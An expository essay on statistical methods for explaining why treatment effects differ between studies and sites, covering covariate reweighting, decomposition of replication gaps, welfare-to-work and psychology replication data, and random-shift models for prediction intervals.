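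Jin and colleagues compute confidence intervals with the jackknife, which leaves out one participant at a time, repeats the calculation, and estimates the standard error from the variation among the results. In simulations with 500 people in each study, their 90% intervals contained the true values about 90% of the time, even when the conditions for entropy balancing were slightly violated.

Step 3 changes if journals published the original study, or researchers chose to repeat it, only because its result was significant. Suppose the true effect equals one standard error. An estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so significant estimates average about 2.45 times the true effect. A perfect replication would then usually find a much smaller effect, even if there were no shift of any kind.

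To correct for this, Jin and colleagues assume that the original study was equally likely to be published and replicated with any p-value below 0.05, and would not have been with a higher one. The estimates then follow a normal distribution with the non-significant part cut off. They find the true gap that makes the observed results most likely under this truncated distribution, and attribute the difference between the observed and corrected gaps to sampling variability. They also adjust the intervals.

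The correction does not account for researchers trying several analyses until one is significant, or for journals preferring very small p-values. It also assumes that the size of the replication does not depend on the original's data, which Jin and colleagues call rather unrealistic, because replicators usually choose a sample large enough to detect the original effect. In their simulations, violating this assumption mattered little unless the replication was small. Without the correction, the intervals for the residual and the total gap missed the true values too often. The intervals for the covariate and mediation parts were less affected, partly because those parts are calculated using only outcomes from the replication.

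### Two simulated replications

Jin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented programme that encourages students to do background reading before class. The original study and its replication each have 500 students, with an average age of about 19 in the original and about 21 in the replication. Encouragement raises the share who do the reading by 50 percentage points in the original but only 25 in the replication, where the programme was run badly.

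In the first simulation, reading adds 2 × (22 − age) points to a test score, so it adds 6 points at age 19 and 2 at age 21. The estimated effects were 3.16 points in the original study and 0.68 in the replication, a gap of −2.48. The method attributed about half of the gap to age and half to lower uptake of reading. The residual was small and not significant, so researchers could expect a replication with younger students and a better-run programme to reproduce the original result.

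The true effects are 0.5 × 6 = 3 points in the original and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points in the replication. Giving the replication the original's ages would raise its effect to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so the true covariate part is −1 and the mediation part is −1.5. If we instead started from the original and changed age first, the parts would be −2 and −0.5. But that order would be hard to estimate by reweighting, because the original has almost no students over 21.

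The second simulation uses the same students but a different test. Reading now adds 6 points for students who have taken calculus and 1 point for everyone else. All the students in the original study have taken calculus, but only about half of those in the replication have, mostly the older ones. Neither study recorded who had taken it. The estimated effects were 3.05 and 0.65, almost the same as before, but this time the residual was large and significant.

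Matching on age makes the disagreement worse. If the replication's students were as young as the original's, only about 13% of them would know calculus, so the expected effect would fall from about 0.9 points to 0.4. The true parts are about +0.5 for covariates, −0.4 for mediation and −2.2 for the residual. The covariate part is positive although the gap is negative, because the older age of the replication's students partly made up for their lack of calculus.

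### What ends up in the residual

The residual is meant to capture causes such as hidden calculus. But because it is calculated by subtraction, it also includes the errors in the other parts, with the opposite sign. In the example of age and diabetes, balancing the separate averages misses a covariate term of +1.2 points. If the CATE is the same in both populations, the true conditional term is zero, but subtraction would give +1.2. Imbalance left by approximate weights has a similar effect.

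The residual also includes model error, meaning any difference between the quantities estimated and the ones intended. Jin and colleagues show that when neither condition for entropy balancing holds, the covariate estimate instead measures how the gap would change if the replication had taken place in the population closest to its own that matches the original on the chosen features. The mediation part needs stronger conditions, for example that outcomes, and not just effects, depend linearly on the balanced features.

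Differences in protocol belong there by definition, although they are not differences between people. Chiu and Dahabreh consider trials that affect outcomes through more than the assigned treatment, for example by monitoring participants more closely or giving them extra counselling. Such extras change the effect only if they help one arm more than the other. For instance, weekly phone calls in one trial might remind patients to take the drug, and the effects in the two trials would then differ even if the same people enrolled in both.

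An analyst can test for some of these problems by also balancing squares and interactions of the features. If the residual shrinks, part of it was probably covariate shift that the simpler weights had missed. If it does not, the cause may be an unmeasured modifier, the protocol or how the studies measured outcomes, and the analyst cannot tell which from the weights. Each added feature also tends to make the weights less even, which makes the test less precise.

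## How much of the difference between real studies do measured covariates explain?

Welfare-to-work programmes provide one of the larger tests. Lu and colleagues pooled three experiments run between 1988 and 1994 at 59 sites in seven American states, with 69,399 participants. Project GAIN taught basic maths and language skills to people who needed them, and offered job-search help, unpaid work experience and referrals to further training. Project Independence concentrated on low-cost job-search help. The National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies (NEWWS) tested six programmes of training and education. Each site randomised its participants to receive these services or be barred from them. The data include 23 covariates, such as earlier earnings, number of dependent children and whether the participant had finished high school.

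### Fifty-nine sites, one common population

Lu and colleagues reweighted each site to the covariate distribution of all 69,399 participants, rather than decompose the gap between every pair of sites, which would have taken 1,711 separate decompositions. If the sites' effects differed only because of their participants' measured characteristics, the reweighted effects would all be equal. Any real variation that remains must come from the programmes, local conditions or unmeasured characteristics.

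Estimates from 59 sites would also vary by chance, even if the true effects were identical. To separate real variation from noise, Lu and colleagues borrowed a statistic from meta-analysis:

Q(v) = Σ_j (estimate_j − overall estimate)² / (se_j² + v),

where se_j is the standard error at site j and v is a guess at the variance of the true effects. If the guess is right, each squared deviation is on average about as large as the number it is divided by, so the 59 fractions add up to about 58. (One is lost because the overall estimate comes from the same data.) The estimate of the true variance is the v that makes Q equal 58.

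In their 2021 preprint, Lu and colleagues applied this method to the programmes' effects on employment two years later. The standard deviation of the true site effects was 6.0 percentage points before reweighting and 5.7 points after. They measured the share explained much as one would calculate R² in a regression:

1 − (5.7 / 6.0)² = 0.0975.

By this measure, the covariates explained just under 10% of the variation between sites. But the 95% confidence interval for the 5.7 points runs from 3.6 to 8.3. If we hold the 6.0 fixed, the share explained would be 64% at the lower end of the interval and −91% at the upper end. A negative share means that the sites differ more after reweighting than before.

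In the published version of the paper (2023), Lu and colleagues report more variation after reweighting than before, so the 10% is not the study's final result. They conclude that differences between the people at each site do not drive the differences in effects and may be hiding some of them.

To see how this could happen, write each site's ATE as h_j + c_j, where h_j is its effect in the common population and c_j is the change due to its own mix of people. Then

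Var(ATE_j) = Var(h_j) + Var(c_j) + 2 Cov(h_j, c_j).

Reweighting removes c_j, which increases the variance if the covariance is negative enough. This happens when the sites with more effective programmes tend to enrol people who gain less. In the exercise course, an extreme case, the ATE was 3.2 points in both cities, so there was no variation to explain. Reweighting both cities to the target's age mix gives 4.4 points in one and 3.2 in the other.

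Adjustment also changed which programmes looked best. GAIN sites initially appeared to have much larger effects than Project Independence sites, but the adjusted estimates largely reversed this. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues suggest that Project Independence may have looked weak because its participants were harder to help. They also warn that these participants were very unlike those in the other two experiments, since every Project Independence site had a larger share of welfare applicants than any other site. Its adjusted effect therefore depends heavily on a few unusual people and has a wide confidence interval.

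A rough calculation shows how little one can learn from a single site. If half the participants find work and the two arms are equal in size, the standard error of a site's effect is 1/√n. This is 3.7 percentage points for the median site of 729 people, and 7.4 points for the effective sample of 181 that remained after reweighting. The true effects vary by only about 6 points across sites. With weights this uneven, a site would need about 4,500 people to reduce the standard error to 3 points. Lu and colleagues similarly found in simulations that all but the largest multisite trials have too few people and too few sites to support meaningful conclusions of this kind.

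### Housing vouchers in five cities

Moving to Opportunity, another American experiment, offered vouchers and practical help to families in public housing so that they could move to areas with less poverty. The effects differed across the experiment's five cities. The original evaluators saw no way to work out why, because there were only five cities and they differed in so many ways.

Rudolph and colleagues (2018) took up the question using individual records and transport methods. As Manke-Reimers and colleagues describe in their review, they adjusted for baseline covariates and compared each transported effect with the observed ones:

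share explained = (source ATE − hybrid effect) / (source ATE − target ATE).

This ratio is the covariate term divided by the gap. For the two hospitals it would be 7.5 / 9.6, or 78%. Two other studies in the review used the same ratio, one on how the housing vouchers worked and one on second-hand smoke and birth weight.

The ratio is unreliable for any pair of cities with similar effects, because it divides by the gap between those effects. Rudolph and colleagues also tested whether a single outcome model fitted the cities. This test avoids dividing by the gap, but it tests the stricter version of the transportability assumption.

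### Three experiments and their replications

Many experimental results fail to replicate. In a large psychology project, the organisers judged only 39 of 100 replications successful. Replicators often suggest that their results differed because their participants did, for instance by being older or including more women. Jin and colleagues (2023) used their four-part split to check such explanations for three pairs of studies.

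| | Original | Replication | Covariates matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements and memory | 82 students; 1.14 fewer correct answers | 120 students; 0.09 fewer | Depression, age, sex, vividness and emotionality of the memory |
| Mood and time preference | 69 students; delayed payments valued about $3 higher | 168 students; about 6 cents lower | Religion, religious practice, race |
| Accuracy prompt and Covid-19 news | 856 adults; effect of 0.034 | 1,583 adults; effect of 0.015 | Reflective thinking, science knowledge, attitude to medical care, politics, sex, age |

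Some therapists ask patients with post-traumatic stress to move their eyes from side to side while thinking about the trauma. Houben and colleagues (2018) tested whether this makes people more susceptible to misinformation. Students in Maastricht watched a video of a car crash, then thought about it while watching a dot that either moved from side to side or stayed still. They then read an eyewitness account containing false details and answered 15 questions about the crash. On average, those who had watched the moving dot got 1.14 fewer answers right and accepted 0.85 more false details. When Calvillo and Emami (2019) repeated the experiment in California, those who had watched the moving dot got 0.09 fewer answers right and accepted 0.03 fewer false details.

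Calvillo and Emami's students had much higher depression scores than the participants in Maastricht. Over 13% of the students had moderate or severe depression, compared with nobody in Maastricht. Calvillo and Emami thought this might have contributed to the failure. Jin and colleagues found that matching the students on depression and the other covariates made little or no difference to the gap. The treatment is supposed to work by changing how vivid and emotional the memory is, but matching on these measures after the eye movements also made little or no difference. The remaining gap was large and statistically significant for both outcomes.

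Depression can hardly explain the gap. About 16 of the 120 Californian students had moderate or severe depression. If the other 104 had reacted to watching a moving dot as the Maastricht students did, they would have lost 1.14 correct answers each. For the average loss across all 120 to be only 0.09, the 16 would have had to gain nearly 7 correct answers each, out of 15.

A difference between countries also seems unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Van Schie and Leer (2019) repeated the experiment in the Netherlands and also found little or no effect, so two later studies in different countries have similar results that differ from the original's. The cause may therefore be something about the original study unrelated to who took part.

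**Mood.** Ifcher and Zarghamee (2011) showed American students either a comedy montage or a nature clip and then asked them to value 30 delayed payments. The comedy raised the average valuation by about $3 (p = 0.027). Camerer and colleagues (2016) found almost no effect among students in Britain and argued that the comedy had failed to cheer them up. Their treated students were in a worse mood than the controls, the opposite of the original pattern. The comedian in the montage had died since the original study, and 13% of the treated students said the clip had made them sadder, compared with 6% in the original.

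This is a claim about mediation, so Jin and colleagues matched the two studies on mood and self-reported happiness as well as on the covariates. Neither step brought the effects closer together. The effect in the British sample was still slightly negative after it was reweighted to match the American students' mood and background.

What the residual means depends on what one assumes about publication. If the original study would have been published with any p-value, the residual is significant and suggests that some unmeasured factor differed. If the study would have been published and replicated only with a p-value below 0.05, selection and chance could account for the whole gap. Correcting for this selection made almost no difference to the eye-movement study, because its p-values were far below the threshold.

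**Accuracy prompts.** Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked people how likely they would be to share 30 headlines about Covid-19, half of them false. Participants in the treatment group first rated the accuracy of an unrelated headline, to get them thinking about accuracy. The effect of interest is how much this widened the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines. It was 0.034 in the original study and 0.015 in the replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021). In the original, the prompt made people more willing to share true headlines, while in the replication it made them less willing to share false ones.

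The covariates were much better here than in the mood studies, because they included traits that plausibly affect how people judge news. Participants in the replication also scored about 20% higher on a test of reflective thinking and 10% higher on a science quiz. Yet the estimated part of the gap explained by these covariates was close to zero. One likely reason is that the prompt's effect did not vary significantly with most of these traits, as Pennycook and colleagues had already found.

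But when Jin and colleagues analysed true and false headlines separately, adjusting for the covariates roughly halved the gap for each. Reweighting made the replication's effect larger for true headlines and smaller for false ones, and these changes cancelled out in the combined measure. None of these covariate estimates was statistically significant, and chance could also explain the gap in the combined measure.

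Jin and colleagues report the decomposition in only one order, which holds the replication's CATE fixed. The other order might give a different covariate part, as Quintero and colleagues found in their intensive-care data. The sample is also small, with only three pairs of studies, and unusual, because two of the original findings nearly disappeared in replication.

### Forecasting across 65 sites

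In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin and colleagues carried out a broader test using data from two projects in which many laboratories ran the same psychology experiments. The Pipeline project repeated findings about moral judgement that had not yet appeared in a journal. Many Labs 1 repeated well-known effects such as anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to influence a later guess. Together the projects provide 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

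These data can be used to test transport as a forecast from one site, the source, to another, the target. The analyst adjusts the source's result to the target's covariates, puts a 95% prediction interval around the adjusted result, and checks whether the interval contains the target's own estimate. The interval allows for sampling error at both sites. If covariate shift were the only other difference and the adjustment corrected for it, about 95% of such intervals would contain the target's estimate.

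Jin and colleagues found that intervals adjusted only for covariates contained the target's estimate less often than that. In some cases they did worse than intervals with no adjustment at all. (They also construct intervals that allow for conditional shift.)

Sampling error by itself does not explain this, because the intervals are already supposed to include it. Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of s from sampling, and conditional shift adds an independent error with a standard deviation of t. If both errors are normal and average zero, an interval that allows only for sampling contains the target's estimate with probability

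P(|Z| < 1.96 × s / √(s² + t²)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. With no conditional shift this is 95%. If t equals s, it is 83%. If both studies then become four times as large, s halves while t stays the same, and the probability falls to 62%. Larger samples make the intervals narrower without making the two places more alike.

The same formula suggests that adjustment could make coverage worse by reducing s. Adjusting for covariates that predict the outcome can do this, because the regression removes some of the variation between people. If s fell by a fifth and t stayed the same, coverage would fall from 83% to 78%. Adjustment can also move the estimate in the wrong direction, as it did for the students whose knowledge of calculus had not been recorded.

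### The choice of covariates

Researchers can adjust only for covariates that were recorded, and they often say little about why they chose the ones they did. In 12 of the 20 applied studies that Manke-Reimers and colleagues reviewed, the researchers reported no specific approach and said only that they had adjusted for baseline characteristics or for potential effect modifiers they had measured. In only four studies does the choice seem to have been based on earlier literature, clinical knowledge or expert opinion. The mood studies show the risk of adjusting for whatever was measured, since there is no obvious reason why the effect of a comedy clip on how much people value delayed payments should depend on religion.

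Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing omitted moderators*, instead started with characteristics that studies usually leave out, and looked at interventions that consist of a text to read. A conference abstract on this work, *Using Cognitive Variables to Explain Why Effect Sizes Differ*, describes five preregistered studies with more than 11,000 respondents from one in-person panel and 10 online ones. The effects varied a lot between panels. Attentiveness, experience, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge) helped to explain the variation.

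Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that these factors were related to effect sizes partly through the intensity of the manipulation and partly directly. Attentiveness is a simple example. Suppose a text changes its readers' answers by 10 points and has no effect on people who skip it. If 90% of one panel and 50% of another read it, the average effects are 9 and 5 points. Measuring attentiveness beforehand could move much of this difference from the conditional term to the covariate term.

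This result is more encouraging than the others because it suggests that some of what looks like conditional shift comes from traits that a short questionnaire could measure. It may not extend far, since online panels plausibly differ more in attentiveness than, say, the patients of two hospitals, and a drug's effect does not depend on careful reading. The studies of accuracy prompts also measured reflective thinking and science knowledge, which are close to two of the four factors. Adjusting for these and the other covariates explained almost none of the gap in the combined measure, although it roughly halved the separate gaps for true and false headlines.

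### Why the covariate part is often small

Small samples could account for the gap between the two studies of accuracy prompts, and they leave the welfare-to-work result very uncertain, but they do not explain why the eye-movement studies differ. The replication's p-value of 0.68 implies a standard error of about 0.2 correct answers, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.3, far from the original estimate of −1.14.

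In other cases the studies differed in their treatments or measurements, and reweighting participants cannot correct for that. The replication of the accuracy prompt used 30 new headlines because the old ones were out of date. In California, the experimenters also asked students how they had chosen each answer and used a newer edition of the depression questionnaire. The welfare-to-work sites offered different services, so their effects would probably have differed even with identical participants.

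When a trial site's result is far from what its patients' characteristics predict, the unexplained difference is a reason to investigate the site. Berkowitz and colleagues (2019), whose study is included in the review by Manke-Reimers and colleagues, asked whether transport methods could reveal anomalies at particular sites that standard checks miss.

This explanation is weaker for Pipeline and Many Labs 1, where the laboratories were trying to run the same experiments. For that reason, and because of the number of studies, the low coverage there is the best evidence that people with the same recorded characteristics often respond differently in different places. It does not show that the differences are large, because with big enough samples even a modest conditional shift would noticeably reduce coverage.

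If badly chosen covariates leave out an effect modifier, that omission is itself a source of conditional shift. In practice, it matters whether anyone could have measured the missing modifier. Researchers can record attentiveness and adjust for it because it varies within every panel, but reweighting cannot adjust for the local job market, which is the same for everyone at a welfare-to-work site. In their preprint, Lu and colleagues thought that features of the sites were the more likely explanation in the case of the welfare programmes.

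Most of this evidence comes from psychology experiments and American social programmes, and medicine could be different. In the opioid example, adjusting for covariates changed the estimated effect from 9.7 to 31.0 points, a much larger shift than in any of the replications. But nobody observed the effect in the target population, so we don't know whether the adjustment made the estimate more accurate. The same is true of much of the applied work, because the reviewed studies that lacked treatment and outcome data from the target could not check their forecasts against the actual effect there.

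## Can the measured shift in covariates predict the conditional shift that is not measured?

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin and colleagues propose that the size of the covariate shift may indicate the size of the conditional shift, even though adjusting for the target's covariates did little to reduce the differences between laboratories' results. If two groups of participants hardly differ in age, education and politics, they may also hardly differ in characteristics that nobody recorded. A forecaster who sees large differences in the recorded characteristics should expect larger hidden differences too, and give a wider range of possible effects.

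### Two shifts on a common scale

To compare the sizes of the two shifts, Jin and colleagues divide the covariate term and the conditional term by a standard deviation each.

They start with a number for each participant, φ, whose average is the treatment effect. In a trial that treats half its participants, φ is 2Y for a treated person and −2Y for an untreated one. (If the trial treats a share π, these become Y/π and −Y/(1 − π).) The average of φ over the whole source is ATE_P, and its average among people with covariates x is τ_P(x). The two standardised measures are

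relative covariate shift = |E_Q[τ_P(X)] − E_P[τ_P(X)]| / sd_P(τ_P(X))

relative conditional shift = E_Q[φ − τ_P(X)] / sd_P(φ − τ_P(X)).

One numerator is the absolute value of the covariate term, and the other is the conditional term. Both measures stay the same whether the outcome is in dollars or cents.

The first measure is hard to estimate when the covariates say little about who benefits. τ_P(X) then barely varies, and the calculation divides one small, noisy number by another. Jin and colleagues therefore replace it with a measure that uses only the averages of the L covariates:

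t_X = √[(1/L) Σ_ℓ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ)].

This formula assumes that the covariates are uncorrelated, or that the analyst has transformed them to be uncorrelated. If average age differs by 0.4 standard deviations and average education by 0.2, then t_X is √[(0.16 + 0.04)/2], or about 0.32.

Jin and colleagues estimated covariate shift and conditional shift for every pair of sites in the Pipeline and Many Labs 1 projects. The covariate measure was usually larger, and the two tended to rise together. For example, an American site and a foreign site tended to differ more on both measures than two American sites did.

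This is consistent with the earlier evidence that measured covariates explain little of the difference between studies, because a covariate shift can be larger than the conditional shift when both are standardised and still contribute less to the difference. Suppose the standardised covariate and conditional shifts are 0.3 and 0.15, and the standard deviations of τ_P(X) and φ − τ_P(X) are 0.2 and 2. The raw terms are then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, so the covariates account for only a sixth of the gap of 0.36. In an appendix to the 2024 preprint, Jin and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Without the scaling, the conditional shift was usually the larger of the two, because φ − τ_P(X) varied far more than τ_P(X).

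### Noise from the coin toss

Part of that variation comes from random assignment rather than from differences in how people respond. Suppose a trial treats half its participants. A patient who would recover with or without the drug has an effect of zero, but her φ is 2 if she gets the drug and −2 if she does not. In general, a person's φ is higher than her own effect by Y(1) + Y(0) if she is treated, and lower by the same amount if she is not.

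Suppose that, among people with the same covariates, individual effects have a standard deviation of 1, and that the average of (Y(1) + Y(0))² is 9. The variance of φ − τ_P(X) is then 1 + 9 = 10, and its standard deviation is about 3.2. A conditional term of 0.3 is 0.3 standard deviations of individual effects, but the relative conditional shift is only 0.3/3.2, or about 0.09. A small relative conditional shift therefore does not show that people in the two places respond similarly.

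The noise even depends on where the outcome scale starts. Adding 10 points to everyone's score leaves every effect unchanged but raises Y(1) + Y(0) by 20. Analysts can avoid this by centring the outcomes first.

### A population changed at random

To explain why covariates and responses might shift by similar amounts, Jin and colleagues use a model in which the target is a randomly altered copy of the source:

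1. Divide the source population into M small regions with equal shares of people. People in the same region have similar covariates X and similar unmeasured modifiers U.
2. Draw an independent, positive random weight W for each region, from a distribution with an average of 1.
3. Multiply each region's share by its weight, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.

One region might consist of attentive young men with little education, and the target population might happen to have 20% more of them. The treatment assignment does not change, because the experimenters control it.

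The model is meant for studies whose organisers try to do the same thing at every site but fall short in many small ways. The Pipeline project invited laboratories with access to populations in which theory predicted the original finding would replicate. Many Labs 1 accepted laboratories that volunteered. No one in either project set out to make the sites different.

Now take any characteristic f whose average in the source is zero, and let f_m be its average in region m. Its average in the target is

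E_Q[f] = Σ_m W_m f_m / Σ_m W_m ≈ (1/M) Σ_m (W_m − 1) f_m.

The approximation holds because the f_m add up to zero and the weights average about 1. The terms in the last sum are independent, so their variances add:

Var(E_Q[f]) ≈ (1/M²) Σ_m Var(W) f_m² ≈ δ² Var_P(f), where δ² = Var(W)/M.

The last step works because small regions capture nearly all the variation in f. E_Q[f] is also roughly normal because it is a sum of many small independent terms.

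The shift variance δ² does not depend on f. After standardisation, the averages of age, attentiveness and any other characteristic all move by random amounts with the same standard deviation, δ. We can therefore estimate δ from the covariates, even without measured outcomes in the target.

With samples of n_P and n_Q people, there is sampling error as well. Jin and colleagues prove that the difference between the two sample averages is approximately normal in large samples, with mean zero and variance

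(1/n_P + 1/n_Q) Var_P(f) + δ² Var_P(E_P[f | X, U]).

They call this result a distributional central limit theorem. Here f can also depend on the treatment, as φ does. The second variance leaves out the coin-toss noise, because the random shift does not alter the coin toss.

Suppose there are 125 regions, and each weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The variance of the weights is 0.25, so δ² = 0.25/125 = 0.002. If each sample has 500 people, sampling adds 0.004, so the difference in a standardised covariate has a variance of 0.006. Larger samples would reduce the sampling variance but not the 0.002 that comes from distributional uncertainty.

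*Beyond Reweighting* gives a different formula for δ², E[W²]/(M E[W]²), in both the 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025. This formula has the second moment of the weights where the variance should be. If every weight equals 1, the target is identical to the source and δ² must be zero, but the formula gives 1/M. In the example it gives 0.01, which is five times the correct value. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) state and prove the theorem with the variance form in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*. The error does not affect the prediction intervals in *Beyond Reweighting*, because they use the measured covariate shift and not this formula.

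### Why the covariate measure tends to be larger

For a single standardised covariate, the squared difference between the two samples averages 1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ². The squared relative conditional shift averages 1/n_P + 1/n_Q + κδ², where κ is the share of the variance of φ − τ_P(X) that comes from differences between people's effects and not from the coin toss. Because κ cannot exceed 1, the conditional shift tends to be the smaller of the two. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, κ is 0.1.

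With many covariates, t_X is close to its expected value because chance differences in the individual covariates average out. The conditional shift is a single random draw, so its ratio to t_X is roughly normal with mean zero. The table shows how often t_X would be the larger of the two under the model if δ² is 0.002.

| κ | People in each sample | Standard deviation of the ratio | How often t_X is larger |
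|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | 1.00 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.84 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 95% |

So the model explains why the covariate shift is usually larger, but not why it should be larger 95% of the time. Reaching 95% takes either large samples and a lot of coin-toss noise, or covariates that have shifted more than the model predicts.

The observed ratios looked roughly normal for most hypotheses, which fits a shift made of many small random changes. Jin and colleagues suggest 0.75 as a reasonable standard deviation for choosing a bound from a normal distribution. At that value, t_X would be larger than the conditional shift 82% of the time, and a 95% bound would have to be about 1.5 times t_X.

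### From a bound to a prediction interval

A bound on the ratio gives an interval for the result that a trial in the target would find. If the ratio lies between r_L and r_U, the interval runs from

hybrid estimate + r_L × t_X × sd_P(φ − τ_P(X))

to the same expression with r_U in place of r_L. Everything except the two bounds can be estimated from the source's full data and the target's covariates. Take a hybrid estimate of 1.0 point, a t_X of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. With bounds of −1 and 1, the interval is 1.0 ± 0.6, or 0.4 to 1.6 points. If the conditional term is 0.30, as in the earlier example, the target's effect is 1.3 points and falls inside.

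Jin and colleagues set the bounds at −1 and 1 if they have no other data. If they have data from earlier experiments at the same sites, they calculate the ratio for each pair of sites in those experiments and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the bounds.

They compared these intervals with three others in the Pipeline and Many Labs 1 data:

- **Unadjusted intervals**, which allow only for sampling error, contained the target's estimate less than 95% of the time.
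- **Worst-case intervals** allow the target's outcomes to differ in the most damaging way within a fixed distance. They reached 95% but were much wider than the intervals with bounds of −1 and 1. Jin and colleagues set the distance using outcomes from all the sites, which a real forecaster would not have.
- **Oracle intervals** use the true distribution of the ratio for the hypothesis in question, which is also unavailable in practice.

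The intervals with bounds of −1 and 1 reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Those with bounds from other experiments came close to 95% and were about as wide as the oracle intervals.

Constant bounds therefore did better than the random-shift model alone would predict, probably because the covariates at these sites had shifted more than the responses had. Participants at laboratories in different countries differ systematically in age, politics and education, and those differences widen the intervals.

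The coverage figures average over pairs of sites, and pairs that share a site are not independent. With 36 sites there are 1,260 ordered pairs but only 36 experiments. If every forecast for one site missed, that would be 35 pairs, or less than 3% of the total, so average coverage could still be 95%.

### When part of the shift is systematic

The shift between the two hospitals is not random, and the resulting interval is too wide to be useful. Patients aged 65 and over make up 20% of the first hospital's patients and 70% of the second's. The standard deviation of the age indicator in the source is 0.4, so t_X is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. With recovery coded as 1 and non-recovery as 0, the standard deviation of φ − τ_P(X) is about 1.47. The interval is then 9.5 ± 183 percentage points, which includes every possible effect, from −100 to 100 points.

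It is this wide because the calculation treats the age difference as random and so assumes equally large changes in everything else. But the second hospital may simply specialise in older patients. For a target like this, Jin and Rothenhäusler split the shift into two steps. A systematic shift first changes the distribution of some covariates, such as age, and a random shift then acts on the whole population. They reweight to correct for the systematic shift, but pool the two samples to handle the random one, because any correction for it would be fitting noise.

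### How much weight to give each sample

Pooling is easiest to see when the whole shift is random and the goal is an average outcome. Let g(x) be a model that predicts outcomes from covariates, fitted in the source. The estimator is

source average of Y − g(X) + α × source average of g(X) + (1 − α) × target average of g(X).

The estimate equals the source's average outcome when α is 1 and is predicted entirely from the target's covariates when α is 0. For a treatment effect, the analyst computes the estimate separately for treated and untreated people and takes the difference.

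It may seem odd to use the source's covariates at all when the target's are available. But the target's covariates are only a sample, and the source's average is another noisy measurement of nearly the same thing. As an estimate of the target population's average prediction, the source average has an error variance of (1/n_P + δ²) Var(g), and the target average has one of Var(g)/n_Q. The errors are independent, so the best α minimises

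α² (1/n_P + δ²) + (1 − α)² / n_Q.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = (1/n_Q) / (1/n_P + δ² + 1/n_Q).

If both samples have 500 people and δ² is 0.002, then α = 0.002/0.006, or one third. The 500 people in the source sample count as 1/(0.002 + 0.002) = 250 people from the target, which is a third of the combined 750. Even a source sample of a million people would count as at most 1/δ² = 500 people from the target.

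The resulting estimate is biased for any particular target. Jin and Rothenhäusler prove only that the bias averages to zero over all the targets that the random shift could have produced. Reweighting has a stronger guarantee, because it is right for the particular target, but only if the covariate-shift assumption holds.

They also compare pooling with weights that balance the covariates exactly, in a setting where the outcome model is correct. The variance of balancing minus that of pooling is

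(1/n_Q − 1/(n_Q + n*)) Var(g) + (σ²/n_P) × (average squared weight − 1),

where n* = 1/(1/n_P + δ²) is the number of people the source is worth and σ² is the variance of Y − g(X). Suppose Var(g) is 0.1, σ² is 1 and balancing halves the effective sample size, so that the average squared weight is 2. With samples of 500 and a δ² of 0.002 as before, the variance is 0.0062 for balancing and 0.0041 for pooling. About 97% of this improvement comes from leaving individuals unweighted, and only 3% from the use of both samples to average the predictions. When covariates predict outcomes poorly, as they did in many of these experiments, the choice of α matters much less than the decision not to reweight.

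### Reweighting for age and pooling the rest

The hybrid estimator reweights only on the covariates that have shifted systematically. Call these D, and let w_D(x) be the density ratio for the systematic step alone. The estimator is

source average of w_D(X) × (Y − m(X)) + target average of m(X).

Here m(x) mixes a model that predicts outcomes from all covariates with one that uses only D. The share given to the full model is

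λ(x) = (w_D(x)/n_P + δ²) / (w_D(x)/n_P + δ² + 1/n_Q).

The full model's weight, λ, is 1 − α with n_P replaced by n_P/w_D(x), the source's effective sample size at x. In the hospital example, the age weights w_D are 0.375 for younger patients and 3.5 for older ones. With 500 patients in each sample and a δ² of 0.002, λ is 0.58 for younger patients and 0.82 for older ones. It is higher for older patients because the source has few of them, so the estimate relies more on the target's detailed covariates.

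The analyst must also decide which covariates belong in D. Sometimes this is obvious, for example when a study's organisers controlled who could enrol. Otherwise, Jin and Rothenhäusler flag covariates whose averages differ by more than sampling error and the random shift could plausibly produce. With ten candidates outside D, the threshold is 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error includes the random shift. They acknowledge that their theory treats D as known and does not cover this step.

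They estimate δ² as the value that makes the squared standardised differences in the remaining covariates average 1. Lu and colleagues estimated the true variation between welfare-to-work sites in a similar way. For example, if the squared differences average 0.006 in units of each covariate's variance, and sampling accounts for 0.004 of that, the estimate of δ² is 0.002.

That estimate can be very imprecise. With ten uncorrelated covariates and a true δ² of 0.002, 95% of estimates would fall between zero and about 0.008, and many studies record fewer than ten covariates. In simulations, Jin and Rothenhäusler found that intervals using estimated values did almost as well as intervals using the true ones when the whole shift was random, but they drew the simulated populations from the model itself.

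### Laboratories, online panels and American states

Jin and Rothenhäusler tested the estimators on three real datasets. For every ordered pair of sites in each dataset, they forecast the second site's result from the first site's data and the second site's covariates, then compared the forecast with the second site's own estimate. Their two baselines were a doubly robust estimator and balancing weights chosen to vary as little as possible. Both rely on the covariate-shift assumption.

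The Pipeline data suit the random-shift model best, because the organisers tried to keep the studies alike. Both baselines had large errors and low coverage. The pooling and hybrid estimators performed very similarly to each other, with smaller errors and much better coverage than the baselines. For one hypothesis, pooling reduced the typical error by about 40% compared with the doubly robust estimator. Part of the error is chance variation in the target's own estimate, which no method can remove.

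The second data set comes from Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, who deliberately chose panels of respondents that were likely to differ. Jin and Rothenhäusler used 13 panels and four hypotheses. Coverage was often too low for the doubly robust intervals, close to 95% for the balancing intervals, and at least 95% in every panel for the pooling and hybrid intervals. The hybrid estimator typically had the smallest error, as one would expect if the choice of panels had created systematic differences. But simple pooling did almost as well, even though it treats every difference as random.

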